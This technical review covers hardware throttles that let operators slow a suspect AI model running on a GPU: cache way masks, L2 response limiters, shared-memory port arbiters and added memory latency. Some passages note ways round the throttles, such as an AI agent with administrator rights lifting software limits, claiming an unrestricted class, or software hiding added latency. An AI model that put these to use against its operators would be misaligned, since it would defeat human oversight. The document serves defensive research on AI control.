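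MIG divides the cache by whole banks. NVIDIA's *Supported MIG Profiles* lists A100 instances with an eighth, a quarter, half or all of the L2. An instance with fewer banks also has less cache bandwidth, whereas way masking keeps all the banks in use and reduces only their capacity. The instance also gets a smaller share of the cores and main memory. Ma and Forzani cite research in which different combinations of these resources affected some programs much more than others.

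An operator could try to throttle a suspect model by moving it into a small MIG instance, but in many cases this would stop the model altogether. The smallest instance on an 80 GB A100 has 10 GB of memory, too little for the 16 GB of weights in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Models that run across several GPUs would also have a problem, because NVIDIA's *Deployment Considerations* lists the company's library for communication between GPUs as incompatible with MIG.

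MIG is also slow to change, whereas a way mask can change in the middle of a kernel. Turning MIG on requires administrator privileges and, on the A100, a reset of the GPU. After that, an administrator can create and delete instances through the driver, but NVIDIA (2024) describes the partitions as reconfigurable only "When Idle".

### A mask that software cannot reach

CAT and MIG both assume that the people who control the operating system should control the cache. An AI agent with administrator rights could therefore lift a CAT limit by writing one line to a file. In the Princeton design, software has no register, file or command through which it can reach the masks, and only an authenticated trigger can change the level. A program may notice the throttle by timing its own memory requests, but it can't switch it off. (Timing can also reveal information about other programs that share a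 cache.)

Keeping software out makes the throttle less precise. CAT can restrict one program without restricting the others because every memory request carries the class number that the operating system gave the program. Ma and Forzani omit these class numbers, so their mask restricts every program on the GPU. With class numbers, an operator could slow one model while other jobs kept the whole cache, but the hardware would have to rely on the operating system to classify each program correctly. An AI system that had taken over the operating system could assign itself to an unrestricted class.

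## How can a chip's data bandwidth be capped?

Ma and Forzani designed two throttles that limit how fast data is delivered, unlike way masking, which limits how much data the L2 can hold. One spaces out the L2's replies to the cores. The other makes the banks of a core's shared memory take turns. Both slow prefill far more than decode.

### The L2 response limiter

When an L2 bank has the data for a request, it puts a reply in an output buffer, and the interconnect carries the reply to the core. Each of the 40 banks has its own limiter at this output. A counter goes up by one every cycle. When it reaches a chosen number, C, it puts a credit into a one-bit register and resets to zero. A reply can leave only by using up a credit. If there is no credit, the reply waits in an extra buffer that holds one reply, and the replies behind it wait in the L2.

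The trigger sets C, the number of cycles between credits. With C = 1, the bank receives a credit every cycle and runs at full speed. With C = 8, it can send one reply every eight cycles. A new setting takes effect within one cycle.

The table shows one bank over ten cycles with C = 4, starting with no credit and no reply waiting. In this example, a reply can leave in the same cycle its credit appears.

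| Cycle | Counter | New reply | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None | Nothing to send |
| 2 | 2 | X | X waits in the buffer |
| 3 | 3 | None | X still waits |
| 4 | 4, then reset | None | A credit appears and X leaves |
| 5 | 1 | None | Nothing to send |
| 6 | 2 | None | Nothing to send |
| 7 | 3 | None | Nothing to send |
| 8 | 4, then reset | None | A credit appears and stays in the register |
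| 9 | 1 | Y | Y leaves at once with the saved credit |
| 10 | 2 | Z | Z waits for the credit due in cycle 12 |

A simpler circuit would have no credits and would open the output only in every fourth cycle. Y would then miss its slot by one cycle and wait until cycle 12, and Z would wait until cycle 16. Ma and Forzani chose credits to smooth the traffic and avoid this timing problem. The difference matters most for programs that use the L2 lightly. A core that waits for each reply before sending its next request could lose up to three cycles on each request, even though its total demand is well below the cap. Under heavy traffic the two circuits behave identically, because a reply is always waiting and each credit is used as soon as it arrives.

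A saved credit lets some replies leave less than four cycles apart, as Y and Z would. But the register holds only one credit, so a bank cannot accumulate enough credits for a long burst. It can send at most 1,001 replies in 4,000 cycles, instead of 1,000.

The limiter's settings are rather coarse. C is a whole number of cycles, so a bank can run at full rate, a half, a third and so on down to an eighth, with no setting between full and half. But halving the maximum rate has little effect on a program that was using less than half of it.

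To count up to eight, each bank needs three flip-flops. It needs one more for the credit and 256 for the buffer, which holds a reply of 256 bits, or 32 bytes. The total for the simulated A100 is:

(3 + 1 + 256) × 40 banks = 10,400 flip-flops

The buffer accounts for almost all of these flip-flops, and a real A100 would probably need a larger one. Forty banks sending 32 bytes each would deliver 1,280 bytes per cycle, less than the roughly 1,450 that the chip's DRAM can supply. Running the prefill kernel at the A100's peak arithmetic speed would require the L2 to deliver about 3,400 bytes per cycle. Buffers of that width would raise the total to about 28,000 flip-flops, still less than 0.01% of the number of bits the L2 stores.

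### Where the credits come from

Network engineers call this scheme a token bucket. A router adds tokens to the bucket at a steady rate, up to some maximum, and spends them to send data. The rate sets the long-run speed, and the size of the bucket sets the longest burst. Ma and Forzani contrast it with the leaky bucket, which enforces a constant rate by discarding whatever exceeds it. A network can often discard data because the sender can transmit it again, but if a cache discarded a reply, the core would keep waiting for it. The L2 limiter therefore delays replies but never drops them, and its bucket holds only one token.

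Wentzlaff's group at Princeton had already built a credit-based limiter into a processor. In *MITTS*, Zhou and Wentzlaff (2016) wanted to let cloud companies sell memory bandwidth separately from processor time. Their limiter gives each core several bins of credits, one for each range of waiting times between requests. A request that comes soon after the previous one needs a credit from a bin for short gaps. If those bins are empty, the request waits until the gap is long enough to match a bin that still has credits. A customer can therefore pay for occasional bursts or for a slow, steady supply.

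On average, programs ran 18% faster with this system than with the best fixed allocation of bandwidth. The group also had the limiter built into a manufactured 25-core processor, where it took up less than 0.9% of a core's area. This is good evidence that a credit limiter can work in a physical chip, although a GPU sends far more memory traffic than a 25-core processor.

*Camouflage* (2017), co-authored by Wentzlaff, uses similar circuits to protect secrets. On a shared server, one program can learn about another's activity by timing its own memory requests, which take longer when the other program is busy. Camouflage spaces out requests and replies in a preset pattern, and adds fake ones when there is too little real traffic to fill it. In tests, it performed up to 50% better than the best earlier defenses. Ma and Forzani borrow its credit-based limiter but leave out the fake traffic, which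 serves only to hide information.

### The shared-memory port arbiter

NVIDIA's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps, and a core's shared memory also has 32 banks. Each bank has an arbiter, a small circuit that selects which thread to serve in a cycle. A warp whose threads all request data from different banks therefore needs only one cycle.

The throttle adds another layer of arbiters in front of the existing ones. It assigns the real banks to groups, or virtual banks, and lets each group accept only one request per cycle. To halve the number of simultaneous accesses, it pairs the banks. Suppose thread 0 requests data from bank 0, thread 1 requests data from bank 1, and the two banks form a pair. The new arbiter merges the two banks' lists of requests and picks one thread, such as thread 0. It then uses that choice as a mask to block every other thread's request to either bank.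 Bank 0 serves thread 0, while bank 1 receives no request and sits idle. Thread 1 has to wait for a later cycle.

For a cut from 32 accesses to 4, each virtual bank contains eight real banks. If these are neighbors, banks 0 to 7 form one group, banks 8 to 15 the next, and so on. A warp in which each thread reads from the bank with its own number now needs eight cycles:

| Cycle | Threads served |
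|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 8, 16, 24 |
| 2 | 1, 9, 17, 25 |
| 3 | 2, 10, 18, 26 |
| 4 | 3, 11, 19, 27 |
| 5 | 4, 12, 20, 28 |
| 6 | 5, 13, 21, 29 |
| 7 | 6, 14, 22, 30 |
| 8 | 7, 15, 23, 31 |

Each bank delivers four bytes at a time, so the core's shared-memory bandwidth falls from 128 bytes per cycle to 16.

Programs can make at most four accesses per cycle, and some will make fewer. Eight threads that access the eight banks of one group need eight cycles, while the other three groups are idle. If the same data were spread evenly over the four groups, two cycles would be enough. A programmer who knew the grouping could recover some speed by rearranging data, but could never exceed four accesses per cycle. If all 32 threads access different items in a single bank, they need 32 cycles with or without the throttle.

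Ma and Forzani count no additional flip-flops for the arbiter because it consists only of combinational logic, circuits whose output depends only on their present inputs. But a flip-flop count doesn't measure the space the arbiter takes up, and each of the 108 cores needs a copy. It also doesn't measure delay, and signals have to pass through both the new arbiter and the old one in the same cycle. If shared memory is already among the slowest parts of the core, the extra step could force the manufacturer to lower the clock speed, which would slow the chip even when the throttle was off.

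NVIDIA does not publish the circuits inside its cores, so the Princeton design adapts the arbitration logic of Vortex, an open-source GPU. *Vortex* (2021) describes it as a complete GPU for research, with a memory system of many banks and ports. It adds only six instructions to the open RISC-V instruction set and runs on FPGAs, chips whose circuits a user can reconfigure, so researchers can change any part of the design and test the result. According to *Decoupled Control Flow and Data Access in RISC-V GPGPUs* (2025), a Vortex core corresponds to an NVIDIA core with a single subcore, meaning one set of schedulers and arithmetic units. An A100 core has four subcores sharing one memory, so the arbiter may need changes to work in an A100.

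Malek's April 2026 Princeton thesis introduced this shared-memory throttle. Malek first cut various memory resources in a GPU simulator and found that reducing the number of available shared-memory banks limited performance effectively. Malek then designed a circuit that makes this cut while the GPU runs, and implemented and tested it at register-transfer level. A description at this level specifies what a circuit stores and how the stored bits change each clock cycle, in enough detail for software to turn it into logic gates. This brings the throttle closer to a real chip than a change to a simulator's settings would. The public abstract does not give the slowdown, the circuit's area or its effect on clock speed, which a chipmaker would want to know. Princeton restricts the full text to computers in its Mudd Manuscript Library.

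### Budgets instead of credits

Another way to cap bandwidth is to give each core a budget of memory requests for a fixed period and stop it when the budget runs out. *MemGuard* (2013), by Yun, Yao and colleagues, does this in software on ordinary processors. It was meant for systems such as video processing and object tracking, in which a program has to finish on time even if programs on other cores use memory heavily.

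Processors have counters that record how often each core fetches data from memory. MemGuard uses these counters to limit each core's fetches per millisecond. When a core reaches its limit, the operating system suspends that core's programs until the next millisecond begins. On a four-core Intel processor, a test program lost 53% of its speed when programs that used memory heavily ran alongside it. With 1 GB a second reserved for the test program and 0.2 GB a second for the other programs, it kept the speed that its reservation guaranteed.

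These budgets add up to much less than the memory's advertised 6.4 GB a second. DRAM stores data in rows and must open a row before reading it. If requests are spread over several DRAM banks, the memory can open one row while it reads from another, and a 64-byte block takes 10 nanoseconds. If every request needs a new row in the same bank, a block takes 47.5 nanoseconds. Yun and colleagues measured a worst case of 1.2 GB a second and guaranteed the cores no more than that in total. Strict budgets waste a lot of bandwidth, so MemGuard also lets cores use bandwidth that others leave unused. In tests with 29 standard programs, this sharing sped up the background program by 368% and the protected programs by 6%.

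As a safety throttle, MemGuard has the same weakness as CAT because an AI agent with administrator rights could remove it. It also reacts slowly, so within each millisecond a core can use up its whole budget at full speed and then do nothing. *ETM2* (2026) regulates traffic to within microseconds using debugging circuits already in Arm processors, but a microsecond is still about 1,400 cycles on an A100.

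Hardware can enforce budgets over much shorter periods. *Per-Bank Bandwidth Regulation of Shared Last-Level Cache for Real-Time Systems* (Sullivan, Manley and colleagues, 2024) is about stopping an attack in which one program floods a single cache bank with requests. On a Raspberry Pi 4, the attack made another program up to 8.7 times slower, even though each had its own share of the cache. An earlier software regulator could protect the victim, but it slowed the throttled programs by a factor of up to 300, partly because its one-millisecond periods still let large bursts through.

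Their regulator sits between the cores and the cache. It counts requests to each bank separately and renews its budgets every 400 cycles. If each bank can tolerate five requests per period from the throttled cores, a regulator with one budget for the whole cache has to set it at five, in case all the requests go to the same bank. With a budget of five for each of four banks, a program that spreads its requests evenly can send 20 per period.

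Sullivan and colleagues tested both versions on a simulated processor. The attack made the victim 3.52 times slower, and either version reduced the slowdown to 1.03 times. With four banks, a harmless program that made heavy use of the cache ran 5.49 times slower under the single budget but only 1.50 times slower under separate ones. For a processor with four cores, the circuit took up 0.29% of the chip's area and used 2.1% of its power.

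Like this regulator, the Princeton throttles place a control layer between the cores and the memory banks. The L2 limiter also works bank by bank, so it affects programs unequally. A program that spreads its requests over all 40 banks can receive up to 40 replies in C cycles, while one that needs a single bank can receive only one. Programs that rely so heavily on one bank may be uncommon. Of the seven image-processing programs that Sullivan and colleagues examined, most used the banks about equally. The least even program sent 187 times as many requests to one bank as to its least-used bank, but it needed so little data that a cap would hardly have affected it.

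Budgets would allow some rates that the limiter cannot provide by issuing one credit every C cycles. For example, a budget of 300 replies every 400 cycles allows three quarters of the full rate. The drawback is that replies could come in bursts. A budget of 100 replies every 400 cycles has the same average rate as C = 4, but a bank could send all 100 in a row and then stop for 300 cycles.

### Capping DRAM bandwidth instead

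Everything the cores read from DRAM passes through the L2, so the response limiter applies equally to data fetched from DRAM and data already in the cache. A limiter between the L2 and DRAM would affect only requests that miss the cache, so it would slow decode more than prefill, as the narrower DRAM bus did in the simulation.

Chipmakers could build such a cap in several ways. Ma and Forzani note that their credit limiter can be adapted to other buffers in the GPU, which could include those leading to DRAM. *Efficient Bandwidth Regulation at Memory Controller for Mixed Criticality Applications* (Tsamis, Kavvadias and colleagues, 2016) describes a hardware version of MemGuard's algorithm for the memory controller, the circuit through which a chip reaches its DRAM. This version distinguishes traffic with a reserved rate from traffic that uses whatever bandwidth is left. A GPU could also lower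 the DRAM's clock speed with the kind of circuits that already adjust clocks to save power.

Narrowing the bus would be harder on a running chip. GPUs spread their data over all the memory stacks, so disconnecting one would make part of every large matrix unreachable. A manufacturer can avoid the problem by removing stacks before it sells the chip.

The main objection to a DRAM cap is its effect on the rest of the chip. To compare the throttles fairly, Ma and Forzani set each one to slow a kernel by about half, then looked for congestion elsewhere. During prefill, the shared-memory arbiter left the L2, the interconnect and the DRAM about as busy as before, or slightly less. The L2 response limiter lengthened the queues for DRAM but had little effect on the interconnect. The DRAM cuts strained the whole system more, and Ma and Forzani advise against them where harm to other programs is a concern.

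That advice rests on signs of congestion in language-model kernels. Ma and Forzani then measured how much their four selected throttles slowed other kinds of program, but they did not include the DRAM cuts in those tests. MemGuard's figures suggest that a mild DRAM cap might be fairly selective. A program that jumps from row to row may never get near the memory's peak speed, so a cap at half the peak might not slow it at all. Language models can come much closer to the peak because their reads are regular.

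## How can memory delay be added, and when does it matter?

Ma and Forzani slow decode with a fourth throttle, which delays every request before it enters the L2. In their simulation, this reduced decode speed by up to 80% but hardly affected prefill, because the chip could do other prefill work during the delay.

### How a GPU hides delay

Each core has many warps in progress at once. *Introduction to CUDA Performance Optimization* (Elafrou and Collignon, 2024) describes how this works on NVIDIA's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. A core has four schedulers, each of which manages up to 16 warps. In every cycle, a scheduler issues the next instruction from a warp that is ready, skipping any that are still waiting for data. Switching between warps takes no extra time because the core keeps the registers of all its warps on the chip. If all of a scheduler's warps are waiting,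 it issues nothing in that cycle.

A warp can also hide delay by sending several requests before it needs the first reply. Elafrou and Thomas Collignon describe a program that multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, on a chip whose memory takes 1,000 cycles to reply. With one warp per scheduler, one calculation takes 1,006 cycles. Two calculations take 2,011 cycles if the warp finishes the first before requesting the last number for the second, but only 1,008 if it requests all six numbers at the start.

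Prefill can hide delay in both ways. The Princeton kernels work through each tile in steps. Each step loads 16 KB of data and needs about a million operations, which keep a core's Tensor Cores busy for about 512 cycles. *DGNA* (2026) reports that on a real A100, a reply from the L2 takes about 218 cycles from the half of the cache nearer to the core and 379 cycles from the other half. The data for one step can therefore arrive while the core is still working on the previous one. With eight times the latency, the core has to request data at least three or four steps ahead or switch between tiles. Prefill has about 28 tiles per core, and Ma and Forzani attribute its tolerance of delay to its larger pool of ready warps.

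In the decode kernel, a core has at most one tile to work on, and the tile's warps tend to run out of data at the same time. Smaller batches make this worse because the core does less arithmetic with each weight it receives.

Measurements on real chips show the same contrast between the phases. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) reports that on Hopper GPUs, warps spend 70% to 84% of their stalled time during decode waiting for memory. When the model reads a new input, stalled warps mostly wait for the Tensor Cores or for one another. These figures do not separate latency from bandwidth, because a warp stalls the same way whether its data is far away or stuck in a queue. But *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that a decode multiplication for 32 conversations gives an H100 too little parallel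 work, which leaves much of the chip idle.

### Little's law

Little's law gives the amount of data that a program must have on its way at any moment to use the full bandwidth:

data in flight = bandwidth × latency

Elafrou and Thomas Collignon illustrate it with an escalator that has room for one person per step. A new step arrives every two seconds and the ride takes 40 seconds, so the escalator is full when it holds 20 people. If each person waits for the previous one to get off before getting on, it delivers only one person every 40 seconds, although it moves as fast as before.

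A GPU needs 1 MB of data in flight, or about 9 KB per core, to read 2 TB a second from memory with a latency of 500 nanoseconds. If the latency rises to 4,000 nanoseconds and the program still has only 1 MB in flight, the bandwidth falls to 0.25 TB a second, an eighth of the original.

The 500-nanosecond figure allows for some queueing on a busy chip. *DGNA* reports that a read from the A100's DRAM takes about 385 or 546 cycles, depending on the distance, which is about 270 or 390 nanoseconds at full clock speed. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) reports somewhat higher latencies of 475 and 623 cycles.

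Ma and Forzani's throttle lengthens only the L2's part of the trip. In *DGNA*'s measurements for the nearer half of the chip, the L2 accounts for 218 of the 385 cycles, or 57%. Multiplying that part by eight raises the total to 1,911 cycles, about five times the original. A program that could not put more data in flight would run at a fifth of its speed, as the simulated decode kernel did. The close match is partly luck, because the simulator's latencies may differ from the measured ones, and the same calculation for the farther half gives a factor of 5.9. Still, the match suggests that the kernel had a nearly fixed amount of data in flight and could not request more.

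Little's law may also explain why the delay slowed decode attention much less than the matrix multiplications. *SLIM* (2026) reports that attention in Mistral-7B, a small open model, saturates DRAM bandwidth during decode, even though it fills less than 20% of the available warp slots. When a program requests data faster than DRAM can supply it, the requests form a queue. Delaying requests on their way to the L2 shortens this queue at first, and bandwidth falls only once the queue is empty.

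Better software could weaken the throttle by putting more data in flight. Elafrou and Thomas Collignon tested a simple program on an H100 that used only 25% of the memory bandwidth. Doubling the number of warps on each core raised this to 51%. Keeping the original number of warps but having each thread process four items instead of one raised it to 82% and cut the running time from 5.0 to 1.6 milliseconds.

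With the throttle at its deepest setting, reading 2 TB a second would require about 2.7 MB of data in flight, or 25 KB per core. An A100 core has 164 KB of shared memory for the incoming data, so a decode kernel that loaded its weights far enough ahead might hide the delay completely. Ma and Forzani disagree, arguing that their kernels already adapt to the hardware through tiling and load balancing, which leaves little room for improvement. But neither technique necessarily increases the amount of data in flight.

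A firmer obstacle is that the hardware can track only a limited number of memory requests at once. The manual for GPGPU-Sim, the simulator that Accel-Sim grew out of, describes a fixed-size table in each core's cache that records reads still waiting for data. If an A100 can track only slightly more requests than it needs at normal latency, software could recover only part of the lost speed. Simulating a decode kernel that loads data further ahead would show how much it could recover.

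### The delay circuit

Each L2 bank has a buffer and a counter where requests arrive from the interconnect. When the throttle is on, each request waits in the buffer for C extra cycles, timed by the counter, before entering the L2. The trigger sets C, and a new value applies from the next request.

Ma and Forzani allow for delays of up to 1,600 cycles, about eight times the L2's normal latency. Counting that far takes 11 bits. They assume that a request is 256 bits wide, so the total for 40 banks is:

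(11 + 256) × 40 = 10,680 flip-flops

The circuit would then need about as little hardware as the response limiter. But the buffer holds only one request, so the next one cannot enter until the first has left. The table compares this buffer with one that holds four requests and times each one separately. In this example, C = 4 and requests X, Y and Z arrive in successive cycles.

| Request | Arrives | Leaves a one-request buffer | Leaves a four-request buffer |
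|---|---|---|---|
| X | Cycle 1 | Cycle 5 | Cycle 5 |
| Y | Cycle 2 | Cycle 9 | Cycle 6 |
| Z | Cycle 3 | Cycle 13 | Cycle 7 |

The larger buffer delays every request by four cycles but still lets one through per cycle. The smaller buffer adds delay and cuts the rate to one request every four cycles, so it also caps bandwidth.

Under that cap, with C = 1,600, each bank would accept only one request every 1,600 cycles. If each request fetches 32 bytes, the smallest amount that moves between a core and the L2, the whole cache would deliver 1.1 GB a second. Reading the weights of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 for a single token would then take about 14 seconds instead of 8 milliseconds. Fetching 128 bytes per request would make the read only four times faster.

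The Princeton simulation must have let delayed requests overlap. The prefill kernel reads about 6.4 GB from the L2, which without overlap would take nearly six seconds at 1.1 GB a second, compared with a few milliseconds normally. Yet the kernel lost only 3% of its speed. Ma and Forzani describe the simulated delay simply as fixed, but the GPGPU-Sim manual describes a mechanism that allows overlap. Requests pass through a queue that imposes a minimum delay, and the cache can still take one request from the queue every cycle. Accel-Sim has changed much of that older simulator, so its queue may work differently.

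### What an overlapping delay costs

Little's law also gives the size of the buffer. To delay requests without lowering their rate, a bank needs room for as many requests as arrive during the delay. At one request per cycle and a delay of 1,600 cycles, that means 1,600 entries:

1,600 × 256 × 40 = 16,384,000 bits

This is about 1,500 times the published figure and comes to 2 MB, or 5% of the A100's L2 capacity. The next table shows how buffer size limits bandwidth at the longest delay, with 32 bytes per request. The storage figures leave out the counters.

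| Requests each bank can hold | Storage in 40 banks | Highest L2 bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,240 bits | 1.1 GB/s |
| 100 | 1.0 million bits | 113 GB/s |
| 400 | 4.1 million bits | 451 GB/s |
| 1,600 | 16.4 million bits | 1,805 GB/s |

Real programs may send far fewer requests than one per bank per cycle. A small buffer could therefore still slow decode, but it would also slow prefill. The simulated decode kernel used at most 26% of the DRAM bandwidth. With a latency of 385 cycles, that means no more than about 110 requests in flight per bank, so a buffer of that size could delay them all. Prefill would fill the same buffer, which would then limit its bandwidth. A bank with room for 100 requests would deliver data at half the rate of the response limiter's strictest setting, which already reduced prefill's speed by 66%.

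A manufacturer could make the buffer smaller by using ordinary on-chip memory, which is much more compact than flip-flops. If the buffer had one slot for each cycle of delay, the bank could step through the slots in a loop, releasing the old request in each slot and storing a new one. It would then need only one pointer instead of a counter for every request. Read requests might also take fewer than 256 bits, because they carry an address but no data.

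A shorter delay would save more buffer space. If running time grows linearly with L2 latency, as it roughly did in the simulation, about 350 extra cycles would halve decode speed. At one request per cycle, the buffers would need 3.6 million bits, or about 1% of the L2's capacity. That is a modest addition to a large chip, though still over 300 times the published figure.

Little's law suggests that reducing the number of requests each core may have in flight would also slow decode. Unlike adding latency, this would need no large buffer, but it would probably slow prefill even more than decode. At the A100's peak arithmetic speed, the prefill kernel would need about 740 KB of data in flight between the L2 and the cores, roughly five times as much as the decode kernel had.

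### Inserted delays in logic locking

Ma and Forzani compare their delay circuit to logic locking, a defense against the theft of chip designs. Many chip companies hire an outside foundry to manufacture their chips, and the foundry could copy the design. A locked chip works correctly only after its owner loads a secret key, which the foundry never receives.

*Latch-Based Logic Locking* (Sweeney, Zackriya V et al., 2020) proposes a version in which the key controls latches. A latch lets a signal through during one half of the clock cycle and holds it during the other. Depending on the key, two latches in a row can act as a flip-flop, delay a signal by half a cycle, or let it pass straight through. With the wrong key, signals arrive at the wrong time and the chip produces wrong results. Decoy latches make it harder for a thief to work out the correct settings.

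Sweeney and colleagues tested the method on eight circuits and sent locked versions of four for manufacture. With a 256-bit key, the locks increased signal delays by 1.8% on average, power use by 2.5% and circuit area by 24.1%. Extra circuitry for testing the chips brought the increase in area to 61.7%. These results show that designers can add programmable delays to a circuit with little effect on its clock speed.

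A lock otherwise has little in common with the L2 throttle. It shifts signals by half a cycle to corrupt the results, whereas the throttle has to delay requests by hundreds of cycles and leave the results correct. The throttle can do this because cores already wait for memory replies that take varying amounts of time. Building the delay from latches would still take too much circuitry. Delaying 256 wires by 1,600 cycles in each of 40 banks would take two latches per wire for every cycle, equivalent to 16.4 million flip-flops in total.

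Locks and L2 throttles also differ in what an attacker has to discover. To break a lock, an attacker must work out the correct settings. When Sweeney and colleagues attacked their own circuits with 32-bit keys, 38 of 40 attempts failed to finish within four hours. Three years later, *Unraveling Latch Locking Using Machine Learning, Boolean Analysis, and ILP* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) presented an attack that combines deep learning with logical analysis and runs in a manageable time. An L2 throttle has no hidden settings to recover, so its design could be public as long as only authorized people could operate the trigger.

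## What happens when a throttle is switched on, and who else is slowed?

Each of the four circuits can change its setting within about one cycle, but a program already running takes longer to slow down. Ma and Forzani measured this delay by switching the throttles on partway through their two test kernels. In further simulations, they applied cuts in pairs, looked for congestion elsewhere in the chip, and ran six programs unrelated to language models.

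### The first microseconds

The prefill kernel takes about 130,000 cycles to reach a steady pace. Ma and Forzani waited until then, applied a cut, and counted the instructions the chip completed in every 1,000 cycles. The kernel repeats the same work for each tile, so the count is a reasonable measure of progress.

The shared-memory throttle gave the quickest and steadiest result. At the deepest cut, speed settled in about 5,000 cycles and then stayed within 15% of its new level. Milder cuts took 2,000 to 3,000 cycles, although these figures are rough because there was only one sample per 1,000 cycles. The L2 response limiter took 5,000 to 7,000 cycles and left somewhat larger swings. Removing L2 ways took about 80,000 cycles, because the closed ways still held useful data, and speed kept swinging widely afterward. Closing a port or spacing out replies puts a fixed limit on the flow of data,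 while the slowdown from a smaller cache depends on whether the next address is in it.

At the A100's clock speed of 1,410 MHz, 5,000 cycles last 3.5 microseconds and 80,000 cycles last 57 microseconds. The study converts 80,000 cycles to about 50 milliseconds, but that would be 70 million cycles, so the unit should be microseconds. The difference matters because an A100 at its peak speed needs about 0.2 seconds to read a 4,096-token input with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. If the throttle took 50 milliseconds to settle, a quarter of that time would pass first, while 57 microseconds is less than a thousandth of it.

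The chip also has to check that the command to throttle is genuine. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026) presents a circuit that does this in about 1,376 cycles, or roughly a microsecond at the A100's clock speed. Noticing that an AI system is misbehaving will almost always take far longer than the check and the slowdown combined.

Ma and Forzani do not report how quickly a program recovers when the throttle is switched off, which matters after a false alarm. Recovery is probably quick too, since refilling 35 MB of reopened cache could take as little as 17 microseconds at 2 TB a second.

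The runs also show how finely an operator could adjust each throttle. Closing four of 32 shared-memory ports removes an eighth of the bandwidth, but closing four of the last eight removes half of what remains, so the steps get bigger as the cut deepens. The response limiter's first step is its biggest and halves the rate, while its last lowers the rate by only an eighth. The ports are therefore better suited to a mild slowdown, and the response limiter to fine adjustments of a severe one.

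### Decode's long tail

Counting instructions did not work well for decode, because after the L2 became slower to respond, the chip kept completing instructions at a similar rate for much of the run. The delay came at the end, when a few remaining instructions took extremely long to finish. The kernel's total running time still rose as much as it had in the earlier tests.

To see how both can be true, suppose a kernel normally takes 100,000 cycles. With the throttle on, 95% of its instructions still finish within that time, but the rest take another 400,000 cycles. The kernel now takes five times as long, but the instruction count looks almost normal for the first fifth of the run.

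Ma and Forzani explain that enough warps are ready to keep the schedulers busy until the end. This is in some tension with their explanation that delay hurts decode because decode has too little work to fill the wait. Both explanations could be true if the work ran out unevenly, leaving a few warps with a lot still to do.

The size of the slowdown supports the same explanation. The kernel reads about 100 MB of weights using at most 26% of the DRAM bandwidth, so it normally takes at least 270,000 cycles. The throttle adds four times that, or more than a million cycles, but delays each trip to the L2 by about 1,400 cycles. Some warps must therefore wait for more than 700 delayed replies one after another. If the tail does come from unevenly divided work, software that divided it more evenly might recover part of the lost speed.

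To check that the decode throttle is working, an operator should count finished tokens instead of instructions. Each layer of a model needs the previous layer's results, so a long tail in one kernel delays everything after it. By the same estimate, a throttled kernel takes about a millisecond or more, so the slowdown would reach the next token.

### Two limits at once

Ma and Forzani tested pairs of cuts, each deep enough to roughly halve a program's speed on its own. If the two cuts acted independently, using both would leave a quarter of the speed, but most pairs left more. Once one cut has created a bottleneck, the program spends most of its time waiting there, so a second cut elsewhere slows it only a little more.

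A few pairs of throttles cut speed to less than a quarter of normal. Prefill slowed most when fewer L2 cache ways were combined with slower DRAM, through either added latency or a lower clock speed. With a smaller cache, the cores have to read more from DRAM, which is also slower.

Suppose a kernel needs 10 milliseconds for arithmetic and 5 milliseconds for DRAM transfers. The two happen at the same time, so the kernel takes 10 milliseconds. A smaller cache that quadruples the DRAM traffic raises the transfer time to 20 milliseconds and halves the kernel's speed. Cutting DRAM bandwidth to a quarter does the same. Both changes together raise the transfer time to 80 milliseconds, and the kernel runs at an eighth of its original speed. Either change alone uses up the DRAM's idle time, so adding the other slows the kernel by a full factor of four.

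In decode, the effects of a narrower DRAM bus and a slower DRAM clock amplified each other. Both reduce the same bandwidth, and the decode kernel normally leaves most of that bandwidth unused, so the example applies here too. Combining extra DRAM latency with either of these changes had less effect than it would have if their effects were independent. Ma and Forzani suggest that the delay spreads requests out, so fewer of them compete for the reduced bandwidth at once.

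Every amplifying pair they single out includes a DRAM setting, and none of their four chosen throttles acts on DRAM directly. A manufacturer that built only those four could not use these pairs. It could still remove L2 ways and add L2 latency to slow a server that handles both prefill and decode, since each phase is sensitive to a different one of these changes.

### The sign of the correlation score

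Ma and Forzani summarize each pair with a correlation score:

score = log(P_ab × P_base / (P_a × P_b))

P_base is the value without cuts, P_a and P_b are the values with one cut each, and P_ab is the value with both. The paper defines P as performance, meaning speed, and says a positive score means the cuts amplify each other. But with that definition, cuts that amplify each other give a negative score.

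The table shows the score, calculated with natural logarithms, for two cuts that each halve speed. Speed and running time are both 1 without cuts, and either cut alone lowers speed to 0.5 and raises running time to 2.

| Combined effect | Speed with both cuts | Score if P is speed | Score if P is running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | 0.4 | +0.47 | −0.47 |
| Independent | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
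| Amplifying | 0.125 | −0.69 | +0.69 |

The description matches the formula only if P is running time. Ma and Forzani most likely calculated the scores from running times and mislabeled P. If they had used speeds, the pairs they call amplifying would be overlapping, and most of the others would be amplifying. That result would be hard to explain physically, because a smaller cache sends more traffic to DRAM and should make a DRAM cut more harmful.

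### Strain on the rest of the chip

The congestion statistics that led Ma and Forzani to advise against DRAM cuts also show how their four chosen throttles differ. The table lists the main changes when each throttle roughly halves a kernel's speed.

| Throttle and phase | What became busier or slower | What became less busy |
|---|---|---|
| Shared-memory ports, prefill | Memory access inside the cores | The interconnect and, slightly, the L2 |
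| L2 latency, decode | Data fetches, leaving warps idle | The interconnect and the queues for DRAM |
| L2 response rate, prefill | Data fetches and the queues for DRAM | The path from the interconnect to the cores |
| L2 ways, prefill | L2 misses, DRAM reads and data fetches | Request queues, but only at the deepest cut |

During prefill, the shared-memory throttle disturbs the rest of the chip less than the other throttles do because it acts at the end of the data's route. A core that reads its own shared memory more slowly also requests new data from the L2 less often. When shared-memory speed was cut to a quarter or an eighth of normal, memory stalls inside the cores rose to as much as four times their normal level, but traffic outside the cores fell.

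Ma and Forzani prefer to throttle decode by raising L2 latency. This needed the smallest change to halve the kernel's speed, and almost every other statistic stayed near normal or improved. Decode cannot send enough extra requests to make up for the delay, so fewer requests reach the L2 and DRAM each second. But with the one-request buffer in the published design, requests would probably back up into the interconnect.

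The three L2 throttles act on every core, so they also throttle other programs, even when queues are shorter. An operator can limit the shared-memory throttle to some cores, but must then know which ones are running the suspect model.

### Six programs from outside AI

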